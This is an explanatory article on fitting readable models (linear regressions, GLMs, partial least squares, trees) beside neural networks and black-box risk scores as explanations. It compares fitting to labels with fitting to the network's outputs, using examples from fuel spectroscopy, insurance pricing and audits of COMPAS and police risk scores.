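# Fitting a readable model beside a neural network as its explanation: how it is done and where it fails

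## What it means to fit a readable model beside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into a prediction. An automatic training procedure chooses its internal settings, often millions of them. Chemists have used networks to estimate how well a fuel will ignite from the light it scatters, and actuaries have tested them for predicting how many claims a driver will file. The predictions can be good, but a person can't tell from reading the settings why the network made a given prediction. Some analysts therefore fit a second model, simple enough to read, and offer it as the explanation of the network. This second model is usually a linear regression, with one coefficient per input. Analysts produce it in several quite different ways, one of which doesn't use the network at all.

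### What the models compute

X is the table of inputs, with a row for each case (such as a fuel sample or a policyholder) and a column for each input. A row is written x, with entries x₁, …, xₚ. The label y is the true value in the data for that case, which the network should predict. The network is f, its prediction is f(x), and the residual is y − f(x). The readable model is g. It is called a surrogate when someone offers it as an account of f, whatever it was fitted to.

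A linear regression computes a weighted sum:

g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Fitting it means choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared gaps between g(x) and some target. The coefficient b₁ is the change in the output when x₁ goes up by one and the other inputs stay fixed, and it is the same for every case. Insurers mostly use the generalized linear model (GLM), which passes the weighted sum through a fixed curve. In the usual pricing version, belonging to a given age band multiplies the expected number of claims by a constant. Spectra require a different method because neighbouring wavelengths carry nearly the same information and ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The usual choice is partial least squares (PLS), a linear regression on a few weighted sums of the inputs, which *A Review of Machine Learning for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* lists among the most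 widely used methods for such data.

A decision tree sorts each case into one of a limited number of groups through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the driver is under 25 or the car is over ten years old. Every case in a group gets the same prediction, and a reader can trace how the tree reached it by following one path through the tests.

In a standard feed-forward neural network, each node takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts, 2023) describes this design for actuaries. The nonlinear function allows the effect of one input to depend on the others; without it, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear regression. A toy network with one hidden node, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂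 − 1), shows this dependence when both inputs are either 0 or 1. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 if x₂ is 1, but has no effect if x₂ is 0. A tree with two tests can reproduce this function exactly, but a linear regression cannot, because it must give x₁ a single coefficient.

A single node in a neural network is easy to follow, but a network can have millions of weights. *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (Akulich, Anahideh and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with 1,562 inputs, a hidden layer of 5,984 nodes and about 11.8 million adjustable weights, trained on fuel spectra from a dataset of 245. Anyone with the file can print every weight. The network is still opaque because nobody can work through the calculation by hand in a reasonable time and no single weight corresponds to anything a chemist has a name for.

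Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated those two complaints and applied both to supposedly readable models. A regression with enough inputs can be harder to take in than a compact network. Its coefficients are also fragile. For example, vaccination may go with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the regression also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *Predicting Properties from Near-Infrared Spectra with Machine Learning for Improved Polyolefin Differentiation* reports that its own PLS model, built on more than 4,000 wavenumbers, was too tangled to interpret, although other chemists offer PLS as the readable model. The paper therefore searched for a small linear model on a handful of wavenumbers that would reproduce the PLS predictions.

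### Four arrangements

An analyst can fit g beside f in four ways, which differ in what g has to match and in which model makes the decisions afterwards.

An outcome model is a readable model g fitted to the labels, while the decisions still come from the network f. The analyst minimises the sum of (y − g(x))² over the data. The network does not appear in that formula, so g would be exactly the same without it. A reader can therefore learn about f from g only to the extent that two models of the same data happen to resemble each other.

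A mimic model is a g fitted to the network's outputs, so the analyst minimises the sum of (f(x) − g(x))² instead. The labels affect g only through f, so where the network is wrong, a good mimic is wrong in the same way. As with an outcome model, the network still makes the decisions. Turning an outcome model into a mimic takes only a small change in code. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, turns an ordinary decision tree into a surrogate for a neural network by replacing the column of true classes with the classes the network predicted. A reader cannot tell from the finished tree alone which column it was fitted to.

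In joint training the analyst fits both models at once and penalises their disagreement. A simple version minimises

Σ (y − f(x))² + λ Σ (f(x) − g(x))²

where λ sets the price of disagreement. The network shifts towards the readable model as well as the other way round, so the f that comes out is not the f that training alone would have produced. It is normally still the f that makes the decisions.

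The last arrangement is a distilled model that replaces the network. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and its formula can be identical to the mimic's. The difference is that the analyst then uses g instead of f. *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* argues that if a single surrogate explained the whole of a deep model, the deep model would no longer be needed. Once g replaces f, whether g explains f matters much less in practice, because people can read the model that makes the decisions. They still have to ask whether it is accurate enough.

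| Arrangement | What g has to match | Effect on the network | Source of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Labels y | None | Network f |
| Mimic model | Outputs f(x) | None | Network f |
| Joint training | Outputs f(x), while f also adapts to g | Changes f | Usually network f |
| Distilled replacement | Outputs f(x) | Retires f | Readable model g |

Terms vary across the literature, so it is safer to check what the analyst used as the target than to rely on the name of the method. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls the fitting of a mimic "oracle coaching". Engineers use "surrogate" to mean a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, and these stand-ins are often black boxes themselves (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*).

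Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, while accuracy is how closely any model's outputs match the labels. A surrogate is faithful if it depends on the same inputs as the network, in the same way. Fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Mairhöfer and colleagues, who study forests of decision trees rather than networks, warn that a surrogate can match a model's predictions closely and still have a different decision structure.

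### Who does this, and why

In spectroscopy, Akulich and colleagues wanted to predict cetane number, a measure of ignition quality, from Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light. They trained a neural network and a support vector regression (another nonlinear method), then fitted a linear regression to these models' predictions as a "global surrogate", a mimic meant to cover all the data. They also ran PLS on the measured cetane numbers, so their comparison includes both a mimic and an outcome model, each producing a list of important wavelengths. The motive is partly trust, since a chemist could check such a list against known chemistry, and partly hardware, since an engineer could use it to build a smaller spectrometer that records only the useful regions.

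Another spectroscopy paper, *Generative data augmentation and automated optimization of convolutional neural networks*, compares outcome models directly with networks. It sets the coefficients of PLS models beside importance profiles computed from convolutional networks. In one dataset, the coefficients and profiles were fairly similar for two of three target substances but clearly different for the third, where the network also predicted better. Using the PLS coefficients to explain the network would have misdescribed it for that third substance.

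Insurers have reason to fit a readable model because in most jurisdictions they must document their pricing model to a supervisor, who can read a GLM with grouped inputs as a table of rates. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, derive such a table from a black box. For each input, they compute the black box's average prediction as that input varies, merge the values with similar averages into groups, and fit a GLM on the grouped inputs. They call the result a surrogate and intend it to replace the black box in production. But they fit the GLM to the original claims rather than to the black box's predictions, so it is an outcome model whose inputs were grouped using the black box.

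Holvoet and colleagues applied the same workflow to a neural network that corrects the predictions of boosted trees (a large set of small trees, each built to reduce the errors of the ones before). For a low-risk French driver, the surrogate GLM predicted 0.020 claims and the network-based model 0.021. For a high-risk driver, they predicted 0.361 and 0.519. If the insurer prices with the GLM, its rate table fully accounts for the 0.361. If the insurer prices with the network and shows the GLM as the explanation, the high-risk driver gets reasons for a claim rate about 30 per cent lower than the one used to set the premium.

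Actuaries also fit readable models to the predictions of complex ones. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* fits a generalized linear model (GLM) to the predictions of XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on French motor policies. One reason is practical, since many insurers' policy software already accepts GLMs and would need new infrastructure for anything else. The surrogate's errors were nearly identical to XGBoost's, and the article presents this as a good result. But similar errors are limited evidence that the surrogate reproduces XGBoost's predictions, because two models can be equally wrong on average while disagreeing about individual drivers.

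Auditors of risk scores usually do not have the model that produced them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used datasets containing only the inputs, the scores and what later happened to the people scored. It fitted a mimic to the scores and an outcome model to the events. Both had the same readable form, a sum of curves with one per input and sometimes extra terms for pairs of inputs, so the curves could be compared. For COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the two models agreed closely on the number of prior offences but disagreed on race. The mimic put African Americans at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the recorded outcomes supported, though the paper notes that those outcomes may themselves reflect historical discrimination. The mimic is used only to study the original score, which is still the basis for decisions. COMPAS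 is not known to be a neural network, and it is opaque because its workings are commercially secret. A mimic can be fitted despite that secrecy, but it cannot make up for inputs missing from the data.

There is little evidence of how common this practice is. *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data*, a review, describes the global surrogate as one method among several, so researchers in the field know of it. On SAS Communities, a software vendor's forum, *Glass Box Neural Networks* (2022) recommends fitting a regression to a network's output to explain it, and one commenter reports often doing the same. The survey by Palar and colleagues counts 8,097 papers in 2025 matching "machine learning" and "interpretable", but these keywords do not pick out papers that fit a readable model to explain a network. Outcome models would be especially hard to count, because researchers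 can have other reasons to train PLS and a network on the same spectra. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining spectral models, trains both and a support vector machine because all three are widely used and they differ in complexity and readability. Such a pairing is an example of the practice only when someone presents the PLS coefficients as an explanation of the network, and nobody seems to have counted how often that happens.

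### Explaining the network or explaining the world

A person who asks for an explanation may want to know which inputs change the network's output f(x), and how. They may instead want to know about the world the data came from, such as which wavelengths carry information about ignition or which factors are associated with a higher risk of being shot.

The mimic model and the outcome model can give weight to different inputs, as they did in an example from Tan and colleagues. The Chicago Police Department released the data behind a score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the department stated that the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight alone, which matches the department's statement. The outcome model also gave weight to some of the unused inputs, because they help to predict shootings. It was accurate about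 shootings, but an auditor who had fitted only that model and taken it as a description of the score would have wrongly accused the department of using inputs that the score left out, possibly including race and sex.

The fuel study shows how easily explaining the network gets confused with explaining the fuels. Akulich and colleagues graded each method by how far its chosen wavelengths overlapped with 120 that experts had picked from the chemistry. The linear mimic was in the better group and PLS in the worse. Because the grade measures agreement with chemistry, a faithful surrogate should score badly if its network predicts well from wavelengths no chemist would pick, perhaps because they track some quirk of the instrument. The grade is still sensible for an engineer who wants a smaller spectrometer, because that engineer is asking about fuels.

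Some uses of a readable model are uncontroversial because they make no claim about the inside of the network. An outcome model can summarise linear associations in the data, with the usual cautions about regression. A distilled replacement can be judged by its own accuracy. Most importantly, a linear model is a baseline that shows whether the network is worth using. In the fuel study, the lowest mean squared error from linear regression was 88.8, while the network, using all wavelengths, reached 32.3 even on its hardest test, with spectra from a later session. In insurance, Holvoet and colleagues found that their plain feed-forward network did not improve on a carefully built GLM. On the Norwegian data, the network predicted claim numbers worse than every other model they tried, and they judged the GLM sufficient, so an insurer with that portfolio has no reason to use a network that would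 then need explaining.

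## Whether to fit the readable model to the labels or to the network's outputs

A linear regression meant to explain a trained network can be fitted to the labels or to the network's outputs, using the same inputs and rows. A regression fitted to the labels can't be evidence about the network, because its coefficients would be the same if the analyst swapped the network for one trained on random numbers. If the regression is fitted to the outputs instead, a different network will usually produce different coefficients.

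In practice, the coefficients from the two fits often look similar, which is probably why the choice gets so little attention. For least squares, an exact formula gives the difference between them.

### The gap between the fits

Let X be the table of inputs, with a column of ones added for the intercept. Let y be the column of labels and f the column of network outputs for the same rows. Least squares gives

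b(labels) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

b(outputs) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf

Both formulas multiply the target by the same matrix, so subtracting one from the other gives

b(labels) − b(outputs) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − f) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr

where r is the column of residuals. The right-hand side is itself a least-squares fit, the one an analyst would get by regressing the residuals on the inputs. The coefficients therefore differ by whatever linear trend remains in the network's errors.

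Suppose two independent inputs have mean zero and equal variance. The truth is y = x₁ + x₂, but the network has learned to use only x₁, so f = x₁ and the residual is x₂. A linear model has coefficients (1, 1) when fitted to the labels and (1, 0) when fitted to the network's outputs. An analyst who presented the model fitted to the labels as the explanation would tell people that the network relies equally on both inputs, when changing x₂ does not affect its output.

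That network is poor, missing half the variance in the labels. A better network leaves less room for the mistake when the inputs are independent, but it may not when they are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, as neighbouring wavelengths in a spectrum might, and suppose y = x₁ while f = x₂. This network accounts for 98 per cent of the variance in the labels, yet the outcome model has coefficients (1, 0) and the mimic model has coefficients (0, 1), so each relies on a different wavelength. The residuals are tiny, but (XᵀX)⁻¹ has very large entries when inputs nearly duplicate each other, and multiplying by it turns a tiny trend in the residuals into a large difference in coefficients.

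If the residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with every input, Xᵀr is zero and the fits coincide. A network that has learned the average label for every combination of inputs meets this condition, but so do some very inaccurate networks. Suppose the inputs are again independent, now with variance one, and let y = x₁ + x₂ while f = x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₂. The errors have fifty times the variance of the labels, but the product x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁ and with x₂, so both fits give the coefficients (1, 1). The mimic model was fitted to the network, yet it captures only the linear trend in the data. Matching coefficients are therefore not evidence that the network is accurate or even roughly linear. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) proposes calling fits of this kind "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and the name suits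 this case.

The formula for the gap is specific to least squares, but part of the result extends to the models insurers use. In logistic and Poisson regression with their standard link functions, Xᵀr = 0 is again enough to make the fits coincide. For a regression that can take any shape, *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) gives the stronger condition that the residual must average zero at every value of the inputs in the regression, not merely be uncorrelated with them. PLS has no equally simple formula, because its components change with the target.

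A network with enough weights can reproduce its training labels exactly. A mimic model fitted to the training rows is then identical to the outcome model, whatever the network does elsewhere. An analyst who wants to learn about the network should therefore fit the mimic to rows that played no part in training. Those rows don't need labels, so they are often easy to get.

A gap between the mimic's coefficients and the outcome model's can also come from shrinkage in the predictions. Predictions tend to vary less than the labels, because training to keep squared errors small pulls them toward the average. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) proves that, for predictions from ordinary regression, this shrinks the coefficient on another variable by the same factor, provided that the variable is related to the predictions only through the label. So a mimic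 coefficient at 80 per cent of the outcome model's may not mean that the network underweights that input. If every coefficient is at about 80 per cent, general shrinkage is the likelier reason.

### The same gap as a statistician's problem

Statisticians worry about people fitting a mimic model when they want an outcome model. Scientists increasingly do this when they replace expensive measurements with a model's predictions and then regress those predictions on the variables that interest them. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2023) points out that the ordinary analysis of such a regression does not measure the association with the true response. It also shows that one published correction works only under conditions that rarely hold, such as when the prediction model matches the true regression function perfectly.

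*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulation close to the (1, 1) and (1, 0) case. The label is the sum of ten independent inputs plus noise, so the true slope on the first input is 1. Salerno and colleagues trained random forests on different subsets of the inputs, used each forest to predict 1,000 new cases, and regressed the predictions on the first input. The forest with all ten inputs gave a slope near 1. The forest without the first input gave a slope near 0, although its predictions were good overall. Salerno and colleagues treat the 0 as an error because they want to know how the label depends on the input, but it is the right answer for someone who wants to know what the forest uses.

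As a check, they suggest regressing the labels and the predictions separately on the same inputs, wherever labels exist, and comparing the results. An analyst explaining a network can run the same check but interpret the comparison in the opposite direction.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct for the gap. They fit a regression to the predictions on a large unlabelled dataset. They then regress the prediction errors on the inputs in a small labelled dataset and subtract the result, which they call the rectifier, from the first regression's coefficients. For linear regression, the rectifier is the residual term derived above with its sign reversed. If both datasets contained the same rows, the subtraction would give exactly the outcome model. The method is good for learning about proteins or galaxies but wrong for explaining a network, because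 it removes the network's errors from the answer.

### Distill-and-Compare

Tan and colleagues audited the COMPAS and Chicago police scores with a side-by-side regression of this kind, adding several precautions. The mimic model minimises squared error against the scores. The outcome model minimises log loss, a standard measure for yes-or-no outcomes, against what happened to the people scored.

The models share one form because, if one were a tree and the other a regression, a difference between them might come from their form alone. The form also has to permit a comparison, and, as Tan and colleagues remark, it isn't obvious how anyone would compare two decision trees. Their sum of curves can be written as

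prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each curve hᵢ is built from many short trees, and the hᵢⱼ are optional terms for pairs of inputs. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the event happens. An auditor can take any value of any input, such as age 40, and subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic's at that value. A positive difference means the mimic assigns more risk at that age than the recorded outcomes support.

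The subtraction makes sense only if the curves are on the same scale, and raw scores often aren't. The Chicago police score runs from 0 to 500, and the rate of shootings barely changes with the score until about 350, then rises sharply. The people who built the score may have stretched parts of the scale on purpose, or the population may have changed since. Tan and colleagues therefore learn a curve that converts each score into one that is linear in the log-odds of the outcome, and they fit the mimic to the converted scores. They did this for the Chicago score and for one from the lender Lending Club. COMPAS and a New York policing score were already close enough to linear.

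This calibration step can hide some of the score's errors from an auditor. It uses the outcomes, so the mimic is no longer fitted to the score alone. Calibration never reverses the order of two people, but if a score exaggerates the danger of everyone near the top, calibration removes the exaggeration before the comparison starts. After that, the auditor will mostly find disagreements about which inputs matter.

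The last precaution is against noise. Tan and colleagues fit both models on the same sample, repeat the fits over many random splits of the data, and use the spread to put a 95 per cent confidence interval around each difference:

difference ± 1.96 √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 Cov(mimic, outcome))

The covariance term is needed because both models are fitted to data on the same people, so their sampling errors are correlated. The intervals are deliberately wide, but each applies to only one point, so an auditor who scans a whole age curve for gaps should expect to find a few by chance.

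Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose contents they knew. Other researchers had proposed a simple score for whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues computed this score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the mimic all 40 inputs in the data. The mimic recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and gave 0 to every other input. This suggests the software works, but the test was easy. The score is an exact weighted sum with no noise, every input it needs was in the table, and an additive model can represent it perfectly, whereas a neural network would seldom meet all these conditions.

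The Chicago police score is a better test because its formula was not public. The mimic passed by ignoring the eight inputs that the department said it left out, including race and sex, whose absence the department had especially stressed. The outcome model gave weight to the unused inputs, so only the mimic could support the department's claim. The evidence is still weaker than in New York, because the mimic can be checked only against the department's own statement.

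Tan and colleagues go a little too far in suggesting that, when race is not an input, a flat curve for race may also show an auditor whether the score is biased by race. Suppose the score is f = x₁, where x₁ is income, x₂ is race, and the two are correlated. The mimic's coefficients are (1, 0), so its curve for race is flat, but the average score still differs between the races. A flat curve is evidence that the score doesn't depend on race once the other inputs are in the table. An auditor worried about unequal scores should compare the groups' scores directly.

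On COMPAS, the fitted models disagreed about age and sex as well as race. The outcome model put the highest risk at ages 18 and 19, while the mimic put the risk there low. They also disagreed above age 70. The mimic assigned more risk to women than the outcomes supported, and less to men. Tan and colleagues give three possible explanations without choosing one. The curves may be unreliable at the extremes of age, because only 3 per cent of the sample was aged 18 to 20 and only 0.5 per cent was over 70. COMPAS may have too simple a form to combine youth with other facts about a person. It may also use inputs that were missing from the data, and they had a test for this last possibility.

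### Inputs missing from the table

Suppose a score uses employment history, but the auditor's table leaves it out. The mimic will then be furthest from the score for people with unusual employment histories. If employment also helps predict reoffending, the outcome model will tend to be wrong about the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore correlate the sizes of the two models' errors across people. A positive correlation suggests that the table is missing something that the score uses and that matters for the outcome.

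For COMPAS, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals started at zero and reached 0.03 at most. A correlation of 0.1 is small, but other checks supported the same conclusion. No mimic of COMPAS, not even a random forest, had a typical error below about 2 points on the ten-point scale, so a more flexible model did not solve the problem. More data did not help much either. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

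The diagnosis looks right. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) went through the documentation of COMPAS, which draws on a questionnaire of 137 variables. They added court records to the same public data, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected, but still could not reconstruct any of the 12 items on work and education or any of the 10 on substance abuse.

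The test still can't detect an input that the score uses but that is unrelated to the outcome, which may be the kind an auditor most wants to expose. It may also raise false alarms. Yes-or-no outcomes are hardest to predict for people at medium risk, and if their scores are also the hardest to mimic, the errors will correlate even when no input is missing.

A positive result casts doubt on the curves themselves. Rudin and colleagues criticise an earlier additive model of COMPAS, evidently the one by Tan and colleagues, for this reason. They think it probably had the right form but hold that the analysis isn't valid when so many inputs are unmeasured, because the measured inputs stand in for the missing ones. For example, if the score is f = x₁, the table contains only x₂, and the two inputs have equal variance and correlation ρ, then the mimic gives x₂ a coefficient of ρ even though the score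 doesn't depend on it. Comparing the mimic with the outcome model doesn't cancel this out, because the missing input may affect the score more or less than it affects the outcome.

The age curve may be an example. Rudin and colleagues estimated the contribution of age from the lowest scores that people of each age received, and found that it falls steadily with age, starting with the youngest defendants. The mimic's low risk at 18 and 19 contradicts this. Their estimate also depends on assumptions, and only the owner of COMPAS could settle the matter. But the mimic's differences on age, race and sex are better treated as leads to investigate than as findings about COMPAS.

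### What later work kept and what it dropped

Several later audits used a mimic model but left out the comparison. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) fitted a random forest to COMPAS categories, citing Tan and colleagues for the idea, and explained two of the forest's high-risk predictions with LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case. The forest seemed to use demographic inputs, and the paper concluded that COMPAS probably does too. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) did much the same with boosted trees, but added a sensible control, a randomly shuffled race column. Both used the ProPublica data, which had by then failed the test for missing inputs. Neither mimic was readable, so each needed a second explanation, which had its own errors.

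*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone can contest a mimic-based audit of a closed system, such as a shop's recommendation engine, by choosing a different mimic model and getting a different explanation. This is a fair objection to relying on a single mimic. The paper's alternative fits a sum of curves to the system's outputs while hiding random subsets of the inputs, so that each curve records how informative an input is alone or alongside only some of the others. This is still a readable model fitted to a system's outputs, although the paper presents it as a way to do without mimic models. Hiding inputs also makes it more likely that one input will stand in for another, since an input the system ignores becomes informative whenever a correlated input that the system uses is hidden. The curves are therefore fine for predicting what a system will do, but a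 poor guide to which inputs it uses.

Auditors who can query the model have a large advantage over Tan and colleagues, because they can choose the inputs and so avoid the correlations in old records. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined medical risk models with planted flaws, typically in about 16 minutes, and built a surrogate for each from its outputs. These surrogates differed from the audited models by 0.126 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's surrogates in the same study.

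A readable model fitted to the labels can mislead about how a network answers, even when its inputs come from inside the network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and trained linear classifiers on the models' internal states to predict the true answer. The classifiers separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The fit to the labels had found information that the models held but weren't using properly to answer. Laubrock describes this with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model from the 1950s, which separates how well a cue predicts the truth from how much a judge relies on it.

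*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) uses both labels and outputs to build a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points for each risk factor, to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. Pigot and colleagues took the shape of each effect from a trained model, such as a neural network, by averaging its predictions over the other inputs. Then they fitted a regression to the recorded deaths to decide which effects to keep and how heavily to weight them. With data on 50,356 patients, the nomograms from all five source models kept at least 90 per cent of the source's above-chance ability to rank patients by risk in a later period. If the network relies on an effect that the deaths don't support, the regression can drop it, which is useful when the nomogram is meant to replace the network.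 It would be a serious fault in an explanation, but Pigot and colleagues say they are not trying to reproduce the black box.

If the readable model will replace the network, the right target is whichever works better, and that isn't always the labels. *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation* (2019) fitted one decision tree to a complex model's predicted probabilities and another to the choices travellers had made, using the same training data. The tree fitted to the predictions performed significantly better. A probability of 0.7 carries more information than a yes, which helps because a tree has few cases in each group to average over.

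### What an outcome model is good for

A readable model fitted to the labels makes a good baseline even when the complicated model is secret, because the comparison needs only the secret model's predictions. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) made this comparison for COMPAS and found that one input, prior convictions, appeared to account for all of the score's predictive power, which is a strong argument against paying for a secret formula.

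Different inputs can yield equally accurate predictions, so a baseline fitted to the labels can match COMPAS's accuracy using prior convictions without showing that COMPAS relies on them. Rudin and colleagues examined the COMPAS score itself and found that it depended heavily on age and did not seem to depend very strongly on criminal history, so an analyst who treated the baseline as an explanation would have named the wrong input.

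A readable model fitted to labels can also be offered openly as an alternative to the network. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) showed survey participants a readable rule and a black box for the same case, with the estimated accuracy of each, and let them choose. Fewer people chose the rule as its accuracy fell further below the black box's, and about another fifth of the participants stopped choosing it when the loss reached 5 per cent. The rule doesn't have to describe the black box, because anyone who picks the rule gets the rule's own prediction, and the rule is the true reason for that prediction.

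The other good use is to flag cases for review. An insurer can compute f(x) − g(x) for every policyholder, sort by size, and have someone review the largest gaps. The high-risk French driver from the study by Holvoet and colleagues would be near the top of the list. The insurer can't tell from the size of the gap which model is wrong. If the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the network has learned only x₁, the flagged cases are those with extreme values of x₂, and the network is wrong. If the true function contains an interaction that a linear model can't represent, the network may be right on the flagged cases. The insurer can use labels to find out which model is wrong, by waiting for the claims to come in and checking which model was closer on the flagged drivers.

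Comparing an outcome model with a mimic can flag whole groups in the same way. In loans that Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2011, Tan and colleagues found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. The outcome model showed this pattern strongly, but the mimic of the lender's score showed it only faintly. They suggest the lender may have been slow to update its score as the economy changed. Anyone with the company's revision history could check this.

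## Fitting a partial least squares model and reading its weights

For spectra, the analyst usually fits the readable model by partial least squares (PLS). The steps are the same whether the target is the labels or the network's outputs, so y stands for either here.

Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are more inputs than samples, as was the case with data from an iron ore plant described in *PLSaoNET* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An analyser at the plant fires a laser at wet ore and records the emitted light at 6,116 wavelengths. It takes three readings an hour, but training also requires a laboratory measurement of the iron content, and nearly two months of sampling produced only 380 labelled samples. Sun and colleagues cut the inputs to 285 wavelengths around known emission lines, but that was still more than the 180 samples in their training set.

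PLS avoids the problem because it needs only a few weighted sums of the inputs, called components. Principal component analysis also builds weighted sums, but it chooses them only by how much they vary. PLS also takes account of their covariance with the target (Alsouki, Duval and colleagues, 2023, *Dual-sPLS*). A small peak that tracks the target closely is therefore more likely to enter an early component.

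The method is also easy to run, since the number of components is its only setting, and it produces an ordinary linear formula. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, counted 2,224 publications up to 2018 that used PLS in metabolomics, the study of small molecules in samples such as blood and urine. They counted fewer than 500 in total for support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. They attribute this difference to PLS being interpretable, so it is important to know what readers can safely conclude from its weights.

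### The algorithm

The analyst first subtracts the mean from the target and from every column of X. Many analysts also divide each column by its standard deviation, because PLS works with covariances and a column in larger units would otherwise get a larger weight. For a single target, the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weights w = Xᵀy and scale them to length 1. Each weight is proportional to the covariance between one input and the target.
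2. Compute the scores t = Xw. These are the values of the new component, one for each sample.
3. Regress every input on the scores, which gives the loadings v = Xᵀt / (tᵀt), and regress the target on them too, which gives the single number q = yᵀt / (tᵀt).
4. Subtract from X the part that the component accounts for, so that X becomes X − tvᵀ. This step is called deflation.
5. Return to step 1 with the deflated X to get the next component.

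The weight vector in step 1 is the one of length 1 whose component has the largest covariance with the target. Deflation makes each new component uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so the target can be regressed on the components one at a time.

The result can be written as one coefficient per original input. If W and V hold the weights and loadings of all the components, side by side, and q now holds all their regression coefficients, then

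b = W(VᵀW)⁻¹q

The middle term is needed because every weight vector after the first applies to a deflated X, while b has to apply to the original inputs. Alsouki and colleagues print a shorter formula that omits this term and is exact only for a single component. The only matrix to invert has one row per component, so the calculation works even with thousands of wavelengths. If the analyst keeps adding components until nothing left in X helps explain the target, the result is a least-squares solution.

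### A setting chosen for prediction changes the reading

Analysts usually choose the number of components by cross-validation. They split the samples into, say, five parts, fit PLS on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They do this for each number of components and pick the one with the lowest error, or the one beyond which the error barely falls. Mendez and colleagues tried one to six components, repeating the five-part split ten times, and chose two. Sun and colleagues tried one to twenty on a separate validation set and chose thirteen.

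This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but it can go badly wrong as a way to get an explanation. Take two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and let the target be x₁ alone. The covariances with the target are 1 and 0.9, so the first component is proportional to x₁ + 0.9x₂. Its variance is 1 + 0.81 + 1.62 = 3.43 and its covariance with the target is 1.81. The regression coefficient on the component is 1.81/3.43, or 0.528, and multiplying by the weights gives

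b = (0.53, 0.47), with R² = 1.81²/3.43 = 0.955

A reader would conclude that the target depends about equally on both inputs, although it doesn't depend on x₂. The fit wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the model explains 95.5 per cent of the variance.

Deflation then leaves 0.47x₁ − 0.47x₂ in the first column and −0.52x₁ + 0.53x₂ in the second, so the second component is almost exactly the difference between the inputs. It adds 0.47 to the first coefficient and takes 0.47 from the second, giving (1, 0) and an R² of 1. (The shorter formula would give 0.98 and −0.02.)

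Without noise, cross-validation would select the second component. Now suppose the target is x₁ plus noise of the same variance. Estimating one more coefficient from n samples adds roughly 1/n to the expected squared error, while the second component removes 0.045. By this rough calculation, including the component lowers the expected error only with more than about 22 samples. A laboratory with 15 samples would therefore tend to report coefficients near 0.53 and 0.47, while one with 200 samples would report coefficients near 1 and 0 for the same relationship.

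Confidence intervals don't solve this. Mendez and colleagues recommend refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the data and calling an input significant if its 95 per cent interval excludes zero. This is a good way to find coefficients that are unstable from sample to sample, but they fix the number of components before resampling. In the example with one component and a couple of hundred samples, both intervals would be narrow and exclude zero, so x₂ would pass as significant.

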